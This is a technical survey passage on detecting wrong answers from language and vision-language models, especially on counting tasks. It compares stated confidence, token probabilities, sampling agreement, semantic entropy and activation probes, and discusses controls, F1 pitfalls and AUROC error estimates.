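Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained one linear probe to predict how often the model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts, using activations from a prompt that asks only for the answer. They trained a second to predict the confidence the model would state, using activations from a prompt that asks only for confidence.

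Both probes worked, and in Qwen2.5-7B the accuracy probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80. But their weights pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer (1 would mean the same direction). Miao and Ungar conclude that the model contains a good estimate of its own accuracy, but that its stated confidence comes from something else.

Results from pushing Mistral-7B's activations along the stated-confidence direction support the second half of this claim. On mathematics problems, the model's stated confidence averaged 64.7% without a push, 23.1% with a push one way, and 99.0% with an equal push the other way.

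The near-zero cosine is weaker evidence than it seems because the probes used activations from different prompts. Miao and Ungar also computed the average difference between high- and low-confidence activations and the average difference between high- and low-accuracy activations, both under the confidence-only prompt. The cosine between these two differences was 0.26. When the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in one reply, the cosine was −0.63, so activations associated with high stated confidence resembled those associated with low accuracy.

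This is only a weak reason to ask for confidence separately. With the confidence-only prompt, the model estimates how likely it is to get a question right without seeing an answer, so the experiment doesn't test asking for confidence after the model has answered. Gemma 3 27B also reached its 0.74 while giving its answer and confidence together, under instructions not to reason. The harm may come from the reasoning, or it may affect some models more than others.

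Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to steer the model's stated confidence, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven. The method requires the model's weights and a labelled training set, and anyone who has both could use the probe's output directly.

### Training a model to state better numbers

Another approach is to retrain the model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) started from Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its trivia answers. This stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the answer's first token and 0.805 for a linear probe on the last layer.

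He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and counted how many were correct. He then trained the model to give a confidence level for each question, from 5% if no sample was correct to 95% if all ten were. Following his registered plan, he kept only the questions whose most common answer was correct. This removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, and the trained model gave 95% almost every time. AUROC fell to 0.509.

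With all 2,000 questions included, AUROC rose to 0.774. When he shuffled the confidence levels among the questions as a control, it stayed at 0.501. But the retrained model gave almost every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. (Stated confidence also collapsed to two values in an experiment on corrupted arithmetic.) Two values can still be useful if they separate right answers from wrong ones, and here 77% of the answers at 95% were right, compared with 22% of those at 5%. Within each group, though, the user can't tell from the stated confidence which answers to check first.

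Retraining also lowered the model's trivia accuracy from 57.2% to 49.7%. Training on questions that the model usually gets wrong can't be the main cause, because the registered version left those out and lost just as much accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test absent from the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. The successful version was an unplanned second attempt with one model and one random seed, so the result needs repeating.

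Cacioli also reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves, but this is based on the number of correct samples, which requires knowing the right answer. A user who doesn't know it can only count how many samples agree.

### Vision-language models

Stated confidence may be less reliable for images than for text. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave models the same problems as pictures and as text. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.43 on the pictures and 0.20 on the text. It probably also solved fewer of the problems from pictures, which raises ECE when confidence stays high. Some vision-language models were much better calibrated than others. On mathematics problems with diagrams, GPT-4.1 got 43% right with an ECE of 0.54, while o3, which OpenAI trained to reason with images, got 56% right with an ECE of 0.11. The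 study assessed stated confidence only for calibration, and newer models have replaced all of these models.

Where researchers have measured discrimination, the results are mostly poor. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* reports an AUROC of 0.4975, about chance level, for the confidence a medical VLM stated on images of bowel tissue. The 95% interval is narrow (0.494 to 0.501), so a small sample can't explain the result.

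Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, asked Qwen2-VL-2B to choose the right name for a dish from four options. The test used 100 food photographs, first clean and then blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded in 18 ways. Average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% throughout, even when severe darkening cut accuracy to 22%. On the clean photographs, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, compared with 0.92 for the average probability of the answer's tokens.

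The comparison on clean photographs rests on a single error, because the model got 99 of the 100 right. With heavy glare it made 13 errors, and token probability still did better, with an AUROC of 0.91 against 0.69 for stated confidence. But only the severely darkened photographs produced many errors, and there stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.68 and token probability 0.62, a difference well within the margin of error. The data therefore don't fully support the paper's title. Rescaling reduced the ECE of stated confidence on clean images from 0.090 to 0.002, but stated confidence was still no better than chance at finding errors.

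Small models can fail to give a confidence value when asked. Ferdous tried three prompts on SmolVLM, another model of about two billion parameters, and got one in only one of five pilot attempts.

*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest model in the July probing study, by varying the reasoning that the model had written before rating its confidence in what it saw. The probabilities it gave to the possible ratings hardly changed in 64% to 73% of cases, and in 70% to 79% for a version trained to be better calibrated. This suggests that the rating depends little on how the model reached its answer, although a steady rating is not a fault if the altered reasoning was equally good.

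### Stated confidence on counting

There appears to be no published AUROC for stated confidence on counting. The studies that come closest measured something else.

In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) collected photographs with counting questions that are hard even for people, such as how many birds are in a large flock. They asked VLMs for a range that should contain the true count with 95% probability, and found the ranges poorly calibrated. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) reused 13 of these questions with GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, on the original photographs and on degraded copies. They examined only how accuracy on these questions changed as the images got worse, and the trend was weak for most combinations of model and degradation. The evidence covers very few questions, and the models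 are now more than two years old. It also doesn't show how well the ranges rank answers by error, because the ranges could all be too narrow and still be widest for the worst counts.

*CAPTURe* (2025) comes closer to testing whether confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It asked models to count objects arranged in a pattern while a black box covered part of the image, and asked Qwen2-VL for its confidence in each count. Higher confidence went with a smaller percentage error, but only slightly, and for some photographs with partly covered objects, the model was highly confident in a count that was far off. The study related confidence to the size of the error rather than to whether the count was right, so its result can't be converted into an AUROC.

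Token probabilities may also be a weaker alternative for counting tasks than the results on food photographs suggest. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that three VLMs often assigned probabilities above 90% to wrong counts. For a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 92%.

All four models in the July study have public weights, so a researcher could add typed confidence, digit probabilities and P(True) to that experiment without training anything. The outcome is hard to predict from the trivia results. Stated confidence was nearly useless for Gemma 3 4B but about as good as token probability for Gemma 3 27B, and the largest model in the July study has about 8 billion parameters.

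## Sampling several answers and measuring agreement

Self-consistency depends only on whether repeated answers agree, not on the model's rating of its own answer. It began as a way to get better answers.

### From choosing an answer to scoring one

A model that always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding) writes one chain of reasoning and reaches one answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, instead sampled 40 chains for each problem, ignored the reasoning, and took the most common final answer:

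answer = the a for which Σₖ 1[aₖ = a] is largest

Here aₖ is the answer in sample k, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. It relies on correct chains of reasoning ending in the same answer and mistaken ones ending in different answers.

The team also found that the share of samples agreeing with the chosen answer correlated strongly with accuracy, and suggested using it as a measure of uncertainty:

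agreement(a) = (1/K) Σₖ 1[aₖ = a]

K is the number of samples, and 1 − agreement serves as the error score.

The a in this formula has to be the answer the user wants to check, which may not be the most common one. Suppose the greedy answer to the picture of seven circles is "7", and ten samples give six 8s, three 7s and one 9. The agreement for "7" is 0.3, not the 0.6 for "8".

Sampling can look useless when the agreement score ignores the answer being judged. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) compared probes with agreement among five samples on three language models. The probes had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00, while agreement never exceeded 0.54. The test sets supplied both a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, but the agreement score compared the samples only with each other, so both answers had the same expected score.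 Aiersilan attributes the result to this design rather than to a weakness of sampling.

With counts, the user can also measure how far apart the samples are, using their standard deviation:

s = √( Σₖ (aₖ − ā)² / (K − 1) )

where ā is the average of the samples. The six 8s, three 7s and one 9 have a standard deviation of 0.63. Six 8s with a 4, a 5, an 11 and a 12 have the same agreement for "8" but a standard deviation of 2.4.

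For small counts, agreement is a more direct measure than spread, because the question is whether an answer such as "8" is exactly right. For large counts, agreement can be uninformative. If a picture has about 140 dots, ten sampled answers may all differ, whether they lie between 135 and 145 or between 90 and 200. Agreement is 0.1 in both cases, so the spread is needed to distinguish them.

### Semantic entropy

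Free-text answers rarely match word for word. "NYC" and "New York City" count as different answers under the formula above, so the model would seem unsure when it isn't. Semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, then computes the entropy of the groups, with each group's share of the samples as its probability. A second model usually does the grouping by checking whether two answers imply each other.

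This step is unnecessary for integers, because a program can convert "seven" to 7 and check whether two counts are equal. Semantic entropy then becomes ordinary entropy over the sampled counts, about 0.90 for the 6–3–1 split above. It applies to the question as a whole, so "7" and "8" get the same score, whereas agreement is calculated for each answer.

### Why sampling a single digit adds nothing

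Sampling draws each token at random from the model's output probabilities, after adjusting them by a setting called the temperature, T:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

A sampling temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and sampling approaches greedy decoding as T approaches 0.

Suppose the model has to reply with only a digit, and it gives "7" a probability of 0.6. At T = 1, each sample is an independent draw with a 60% chance of being "7". The expected agreement is therefore 0.6, with a standard error of

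√(p(1 − p) / K) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.15

Ten samples give a rough estimate of the answer-token probability. Anyone who can read that probability directly gets the exact value from a single run.

The noise affects how well the detector ranks answers. If the model's answer has a probability of 0.6 for one image and 0.8 for another, agreement across ten samples per image puts the two in the wrong order about 11% of the time and ties them another 12%. The token probabilities always put them in the right order.

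Changing the temperature adds no information, because the samples still depend only on the original probabilities. If those are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then at T = 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the samples agree more often. Samples of a two-digit count also depend only on the token probabilities. If the model writes "12" as two tokens, the probability of "12" is the probability of "1" times the probability of "2" after "1".

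The prompt in the July study told the models to output just the count, so sampling answers under it would only have approximated the probabilities used in the study's entropy baseline. Sampling a single digit is still useful for estimating token probabilities when a provider hides them.

Semantic entropy can look much better than token probability in experiments on free text. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 ways of detecting wrong answers on AOKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that require general knowledge. For Qwen3-VL-8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. Much of this gap probably comes from wording. When a model can phrase the same answer in several ways, the probability of each phrasing is low even if the meaning is certain, and grouping the samples by meaning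 corrects for that. Single-digit answers need almost no such correction because their wording barely varies.

### Varying the reasoning

Sampling adds information if something other than the final digit varies. When a model reasons before answering, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the chains r that it might write:

P(a) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(a | r)

The answer-token probability in one reply is only P(a | r), the probability of the answer given that reply's chain of reasoning. This is often close to 1 even when the chain contains a mistake. Suppose a model counts circles row by row and writes "4 + 4 =". The next token will almost certainly be "8", whether or not both rows really hold four circles. In another sample the model may write "3 + 4 =", and "7" will follow with equal certainty. Because the answer-token probability is high in both replies, the model's uncertainty about the count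 shows only when the replies are compared.

When Wang and colleagues weighted each reasoning chain's vote by its average token probability, PaLM-540B got 74.1% on GSM8K, almost the same as the 74.4% from a plain vote. The probabilities of different chains were too similar to distinguish good chains from bad ones.

Longer reasoning leaves more room for samples to differ. Sampling raised the accuracy of LaMDA-137B, another Google model, from 17.1% to 27.7% when it reasoned in full sentences, but only from 5.0% to 6.5% when it wrote equations alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to the equations being short. These results come from using samples to choose answers, and the models are four years old, but the results fit the single-digit case, where there is no reasoning to vary.

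A user can also check a direct answer against sampled reasoning. If the model answered "8" immediately, the user can ask it ten times to count step by step and record how many of the counts end in 8. This agreement rate is a different kind of evidence from the answer-token probability, but it is only as reliable as the model's step-by-step counting.

### Varying the question or the image

The user can instead rephrase the question or slightly alter the image. The method in *VL-Uncertainty* (2024) blurs the image to different degrees, rewords the question, and computes the entropy of the grouped answers. *HEDGE* (2025) describes several related methods, including one that compares semantic entropy on clean and altered images.

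Ta and colleagues argue for changing only the image. They gave vision-language models every combination of several rewordings of each question and several noisy copies of its image, then grouped the answers by meaning. With Qwen2.5-VL, on average 54% of the answers in a group came from the same wording, while 39% came from the same noisy copy. So the answers depended more on how the question was phrased than on the noise, and disagreement between answers to reworded questions may reflect sensitivity to wording rather than doubt about what the image shows.

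The paper's method makes ten copies of the image, adds a small, fixed amount of random noise to each, and samples one answer per copy. The table shows the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy on AOKVQA, with answers sampled from the original image and from the noisy copies.

| Model | Original image | Noisy copies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.702 | 0.761 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.732 | 0.775 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.747 | 0.788 |

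Adding noise helped all three models, while *VL-Uncertainty*'s combination of blur and rewording beat plain semantic entropy on only two of five. When Ta and colleagues added noise only to the objects named in the question or answer, the AUROC was 0.791, compared with 0.752 when they added it only to the rest of the image. This suggests the disagreement among answers partly reflects how clearly the model can make out the relevant objects.

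On VILP, a set of questions whose wording suggests an answer that contradicts the image, the gain differed between the two models, and the results were still weak for both. For Qwen2.5-VL, AUROC rose from 0.535 with plain semantic entropy, little better than guessing, to 0.650 with the full method, which also groups the answers differently. For Gemma3, it rose only from 0.660 to 0.665.

These test sets cover many kinds of question, and the size of the gain on counting is unknown. Counting also limits which image changes are safe. A horizontal flip keeps the number of objects the same, but a crop can remove an object, and a strong blur can merge two neighbouring objects or erase a small one. The answer would then change because the correct count had changed.

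If the answer is a single digit and the token probabilities are available, there is no need to sample from each altered image. The user can average the probability of the answer over the copies:

score(a) = (1/M) Σₘ P(a | image copy m, question)

With ten flipped or slightly noisy copies of the image, this keeps the information gained by varying the image and removes the randomness of sampling one digit from each copy.

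### Self-consistent errors

Agreement scores cannot flag an error that the model repeats every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are when language models answer trivia and science questions. They classed a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 further samples had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

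The table shows the number of each on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, for some of the models they tested. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Model | Self-consistent | Inconsistent | Self-consistent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,124 | 23,560 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,831 | 17,835 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3,819 | 8,165 | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,303 | 31,076 | 7% |
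| Qwen2.5 7B | 6,531 | 27,987 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4,824 | 11,796 | 29% |

Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors. Self-consistent errors became more common between the smallest and the middle-sized models, then declined slightly, so they make up a growing share of the remaining errors. If this continues, sampling will miss a larger fraction of better models' errors.

The exact numbers depend on the temperature, which was 0.5. Suppose a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative has 0.2. At a temperature of 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.94, and 15 samples all agree about 40% of the time. At a temperature of 1, they all agree less than 4% of the time. Some errors in the table would therefore show disagreement at a higher temperature.

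Tan and colleagues then tested four types of detector on each kind of error, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and the science questions of SciQ. They used equal numbers of both kinds of error, so that the probe had as many wrong answers to learn from in each case. The probe was a small neural network, trained and tested on the same dataset. These are the average AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and dataset:

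| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy does poorly on consistent errors largely because of how they are defined. If all the samples agree on a wrong answer, its entropy is zero, the lowest possible score. Right answers can only tie with it or score higher, so the AUROC falls below 0.5. Sorting errors by agreement also makes semantic entropy look good on inconsistent errors, because their samples always disagree to some extent.

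The results for the other three detectors are more informative, because self-consistent errors aren't defined by what those detectors measure. All three also did worse on these errors, but the probe stayed well above chance, which is the best reason here to think it can add something to sampling. Using a second model's activations improved the probe's performance.

In practice, a model makes both kinds of error. For a fixed detector and a fixed set of right answers, the AUROC on a mixture is the weighted average of the two AUROCs. If 5% of errors are self-consistent, as in the smallest Llama model, semantic entropy would score about 0.86 and the probe 0.90. At 30%, roughly the share in the largest models, semantic entropy would fall to 0.76 and the probe only to 0.88. These estimates are rough because they apply results from mid-sized models to others, and because the team trained a separate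 probe for each kind of error. Still, they show how sampling could look nearly as good as a probe on a weak model and clearly worse on a strong one.

No one appears to have measured how often VLMs make self-consistent errors when counting objects, but there are reasons to expect such errors. LLaVA answered "Four" with a probability of 92% for the picture of three baseball players, so ten samples at T = 1 would all be "Four" 43% of the time. Ta and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-VL's wrong answers on VILP. They converted the activations for the image patches into word probabilities and used these to measure how definite the model's reading of the image was. When the reading was definite, repeated sampling produced little disagreement. Adding noise increased the disagreement, so varying the image may expose some errors that sampling alone repeats.

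Noise is less likely to help when the model counts the wrong thing. *DecoyCount* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,586 real images containing decoys likely to cause a particular mistake, and asked each counting question in a neutral form and again with a cue about how to count. The cue raised accuracy by 12.1 to 22.1 percentage points, so the models could often count correctly but didn't choose the right procedure unaided. Larger reasoning budgets often widened the gap between accuracy with and without the cue. The paper did not measure agreement between repeated answers, but a model that misreads the question in the same way each time will produce self-consistent errors, however long it reasons.

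### What K samples cost

Software that runs the model locally can process the image and question once, store the results, and start every sample from there. Ten samples then take less than ten times as much computation as one.

Suppose the image and question take N tokens and the reply takes R. The first token of the reply comes from the probabilities computed at the end of the prompt, so each reply needs R − 1 further steps. The number of tokens to process for K samples is then:

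without reuse: K · (N + R − 1)

with reuse: N + K · (R − 1)

For a single-digit answer, R is 1 and the second formula gives N, the compute needed for one answer. All the samples come from the same stored probabilities, so drawing them takes almost no extra compute but gives no information beyond those probabilities.

The table shows this calculation for ten samples, assuming 280 tokens for the image, 20 for the question, and 500 for a reply with reasoning. One direct answer takes 300 tokens, and one reasoned answer takes 799.

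| What varies | Reply | Without reuse | With reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | One digit | 3,000 | 300 |
| The wording | One digit | 3,000 | 480 |
| The image | One digit | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| The reasoning | 500 tokens | 7,990 | 5,290 |

If the image comes before the question in the prompt, the model can process the image once and reuse the result for each rewording of the question. Each flipped or noisy image needs a full run of the model. The method of Ta and colleagues therefore takes 11 full runs per question, one for the answer and ten for the noisy copies.

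For reasoning, reuse saves only about a third, because most of the computation goes into generating the replies. These tokens also take longer than the table suggests, because a model can process all the tokens of an image at once but has to generate a chain of reasoning one token at a time. Aiersilan's full comparison of detectors took four to eight hours on one consumer graphics card, and the sampling methods took most of that time.

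Wang and colleagues recommend starting with five or ten samples, which gave most of the improvement in accuracy. An error score may need more, because with five samples an answer's agreement can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so many answers tie. Going from ten samples to 40 halves the standard error of the agreement but requires four times as many replies.

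## Checking that the probe detects errors and not hard images

Vision-language models make more counting errors on crowded images, and crowded images produce different activations from sparse ones. An error probe can therefore score well just by detecting whether an image is crowded. El-Shangiti and colleagues suspect this of the detectors they trained on the image encoder.

The team doesn't raise the same doubt about its main detectors, which read the text decoder, the part that processes the question and writes the answer. The decoder is a better place to look for errors because its activations also contain information about the answer the model is about to give. But the team's count probes could also read the true count from the decoder, so a detector trained there can use the same shortcut.

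### How far the count alone can get

Suppose a model makes these errors on 100 images of each count (the numbers are invented):

| True count | 1 to 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |

The model gives 300 wrong answers and 600 right ones. A detector that uses the true number of circles as its error score has an AUROC of 0.92. But it gives every picture of eight circles the same score, so it can't separate the ones the model miscounted from the ones it counted correctly.

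Something similar could be happening with InternVL2-1B, which got 26.5% of the drawings with mixed colours and shapes right. All nine counts are equally common, so this is equivalent to getting 2.4 of the nine counts right. In the most extreme case, the model would always count one and two objects correctly, get three right 39% of the time, and always get higher counts wrong. Flagging every drawing with three or more objects as an error would then give an F1 of 0.97. The real errors probably don't divide so neatly by count, but El-Shangiti and colleagues don't break them down that way, so a detector with a near-perfect F1 on this model may only be separating few objects from many.

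Detectors that compare two count probes may have the same problem. If both probes are less accurate on crowded images, they will disagree more often on those images, whatever the model answers. When a detector is used to choose which images to ask the model about again, beating random selection doesn't show that it detects errors, because a detector of crowded images would also beat random selection.

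### Comparing images with the same count

The most direct control is to compare right and wrong answers only among images with the same true count:

AUROC_same = Σ_c (e_c · r_c · A_c) / Σ_c (e_c · r_c)

Here e_c and r_c are the numbers of wrong and right answers at count c, and A_c is the AUROC on only the images with that count. The detector that uses only the true count scores exactly 0.5 on this measure. Its failure to separate wrong from right answers at the same count barely lowers ordinary AUROC, because only 9,800 of the 180,000 pairs in the invented example, about 5%, are of images with the same count.

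This control uses only the scores and labels that the experimenter already has, but it doesn't remove every shortcut. Two photographs of seven objects can differ in lighting, overlap and background, and even two drawings can differ in how many colours they contain.

Comparing several answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty. Kirin (2026) did this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using logic puzzles and a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before the model stated a conclusion. Across 73 pairs, each with a right and a wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer as more likely to be correct 74% of the time (95% interval 64% to 83%), so it was detecting more than puzzle difficulty.

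But a simple classifier given only the words in those 48 tokens scored 75%. Over a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right in 76% of the cases where the wrong answer came sooner than the right one and in 52% of the others, so it may have been detecting how soon the answer came. On grade-school maths problems, the probe scored only 53%, which is compatible with guessing.

This test won't work on the July counting probes as they are, because they read the activation just before the answer. Ten sampled answers to one image share that activation and so get the same score. The test needs a probe that reads an activation from the model's reasoning or from the answer itself.

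### Baselines that never see the activations

A probe should also beat a detector that has no access to activations. For counting, the easiest one to build scores each answer by how often the model was wrong when it gave that answer on the training images. If "8" was wrong 70% of the time and "2" was wrong 5% of the time, every new "8" scores 0.70 and every new "2" scores 0.05. This baseline takes almost no effort or compute, so a probe that cannot beat it has no practical use.

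A second baseline does the same with the true count. It measures how much of the probe's score could be due to crowding, but it has no practical use as a detector, because a user who knew the true count wouldn't need one. Neither baseline should receive both counts, since comparing them reveals every error.

Baselines of this kind can be strong in experiments on text. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) predicted the errors of Llama-3-8B with a separate model of 22.7 million parameters, which received only the questions and had little world knowledge. Its AUROC was still between 0.67 and 0.83 on six sets of questions. On the set where it reached 0.83, a probe on Llama's own activations reached 0.89. An equivalent baseline for counting would be a classifier on the activations of an unrelated image encoder. If it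 predicts Qwen3-VL-8B's errors nearly as well as the probe on Qwen's own activations does, that probe is mostly detecting hard images.

Sometimes the shortcut comes from how the test was built. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) examined six datasets for detecting false statements by language models, four of which put both the right and the wrong answer into the prompt. On one of those, a plain comparison of the answers' wording had an AUROC of 0.98. On the two datasets where the model wrote its own answer, that comparison was no better than chance. Trained probes still reached about 0.91 on one of these two, but none of the 22 methods tested exceeded 0.57 on the other.

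Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, decided before testing that a probe would have to beat the best baseline by 0.05 AUROC to count as using information in the activations. Their probe predicted wrong answers to hard maths problems with an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. A classifier using eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often the model backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77 on the same models. The probe beat it by less than the required 0.05.

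Another of their results is hard to explain by difficulty alone. At a cutoff of 0.5, the larger model's probe missed about 80% of the wrong answers to problems the model could hardly ever solve, but only 47% of the wrong answers to problems where it could still have reached a correct answer throughout its reasoning. A probe that detected only difficulty would be expected to miss fewer errors on the harder problems.

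Seo and colleagues estimate what a probe adds by subtracting the baseline's AUROC from the probe's. This can understate the probe's contribution, because two detectors with equal scores may catch different errors. In one of Kirin's tests, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683 and a baseline of token probabilities and facts about the puzzle had 0.681, a difference of 0.002. A classifier that combined the probe with the baseline had 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline alone, although the 95% interval for that gain just included zero.

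Combining the activations with other features takes some care. Kirin first compressed the 24,576 activation numbers and the handful of other features together, which left the other features with almost no weight, so the combined classifier looked no better than the activations alone. Compressing only the activations fixed this.

According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), probing studies usually leave out baselines of this kind. Language models tend to fail on questions about events after their training data ends, so a probe can succeed by detecting recent dates. The paper's dataset weakens this shortcut by including obscure questions about earlier events, which the model also gets wrong. A counting dataset could likewise include hard images with few objects, such as three overlapping shapes in similar colours, and easy images with many, such as nine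 dots in a neat square.

### Shuffled labels

Another common control is to shuffle the error labels, retrain the probe, and test it again. Its AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays higher, something is wrong with the experiment, such as near-copies of the same image in both the training and test sets. One shuffle isn't enough, because its result is noisy. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 30 shuffles for each of their high-scoring results. Kirin used a single shuffle per probe in an experiment on ranking answers, where guessing would be right 28% of the time. The probes trained on shuffled labels were right 33% to 42% of the time, and Kirin could not find out why.

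But ordinary shuffling also breaks the link between errors and crowding, so a probe that detects crowded images falls to 0.5 too and appears to pass.

Shuffling the labels separately within each true count solves this. Images of eight objects then keep their 80% error rate, but the error labels are assigned randomly among them. A probe trained on these labels can learn only how the error rate depends on the count. In the invented example, it could still reach an AUROC of about 0.92, so the real probe would have to score higher than that to provide evidence that it detects more than the effect of count on errors. The July study reports neither kind of shuffle.

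### What F1 hides

A detector that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate e, so

F1 = 2e / (1 + e)

The ratio is 1.47 / 1.735 = 0.85 for InternVL2-1B on the drawings with mixed colours and shapes, and 0.154 / 1.077 = 0.14 for Qwen3-VL-8B on the drawings with one shape in different colours.

These figures assume that precision and recall refer to the wrong answers. El-Shangiti and colleagues don't say whether theirs do. Some software instead averages the F1 for wrong answers and the F1 for right ones, either equally or weighted by how common each is. The table shows the best F1 that a detector can get by flagging every answer or none.

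| How F1 is computed | InternVL2-1B, 73.5% errors | Qwen3-VL-8B, 7.7% errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers only | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Equal average | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Weighted average | 0.62 | 0.89 |

An F1 of 0.85 for Qwen3-VL-8B would be excellent under the first definition and worse than useless under the third.

Even with a single definition, F1 depends on the error rate. Under the first definition, a detector that catches 90% of wrong answers and wrongly flags 28% of right ones has an F1 of 0.90 on the InternVL2-1B drawings and 0.34 on the Qwen3-VL-8B drawings.

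### What 18 errors can show

AUROC avoids this problem, but it is imprecise when errors are rare. Qwen3-VL-8B has a 7.7% error rate, so it gets about 18 of the 234 test images wrong and 216 right. If a detector has an AUROC of, say, 0.85 on these images, the Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the standard error from the AUROC, A, and the numbers of wrong and right answers, n_w and n_r. Medical researchers use this formula to check whether a study has enough patients, as in *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*.

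The formula needs two further quantities. Q₁ is the chance that two random wrong answers both score above a random right one, and Q₂ is the chance that one random wrong answer scores above two random right ones. The formula approximates them as

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) = 0.85 / 1.15 = 0.7391

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) = 1.445 / 1.85 = 0.7811

With A² = 0.7225, the variance is

[A(1 − A) + (n_w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n_r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n_w · n_r)

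= [0.1275 + 17 × 0.0166 + 215 × 0.0586] / (18 × 216)

= 13.0 / 3,888 = 0.0033

The standard error is the square root of this, 0.058, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.96, which is too wide to tell whether the detector is mediocre or excellent.

The formula is an approximation. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a method that works from the individual scores, using 40 sets of results from a program that predicts how drugs bind to proteins. The two methods agreed closely, but differed most on the sets with only 8 and 16 positive cases. With 18 errors, 0.058 is a reasonable but inexact estimate.

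Adding more right answers would hardly reduce the standard error, which would still be 0.057 with 18 errors and an unlimited number of right answers. Bringing it down to 0.02 would take about 150 errors, which means nearly 2,000 test images at this error rate. Averaging over three random seeds doesn't help much either, unless each seed uses different test images.

An easier improvement is five-fold cross-validation. The experimenter divides all 1,170 images into five parts and tests a probe on each part after training it on the other four. This gives about 90 errors to test on and cuts the standard error to roughly 0.026. The extra errors help most when comparing images with the same count, because that comparison splits the errors into nine small groups.

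Setting a minimum number of errors in advance also helps. Kirin required 30. A test on maths problems produced only 21, so Kirin ran a larger one, which produced 85.

### Choosing the best layer

Small test sets also make it risky to choose the best layer on the test images, as the July study may have done. Suppose a model has 36 layers and a probe at any of them would have a true AUROC of 0.85. With 18 errors, the measured values scatter around 0.85 by chance, and the highest will be too high. If the scatter at any two layers has a correlation of ρ, the expected maximum is roughly

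A + 2.1 · SE · √(1 − ρ)

where 2.1 is the expected largest of 36 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If the layers were independent, the best would appear to have an AUROC of 0.97. In practice neighbouring layers hold much the same information and all the probes face the same test images, so ρ is high. At ρ = 0.9, the best layer would appear to reach 0.89.

A 0.04 advantage from choosing the best layer could be enough to put the probe ahead of another detector. Token probability and stated confidence don't get this advantage because they have no layers to choose from. Trying several probe types as well makes the comparison even less fair.

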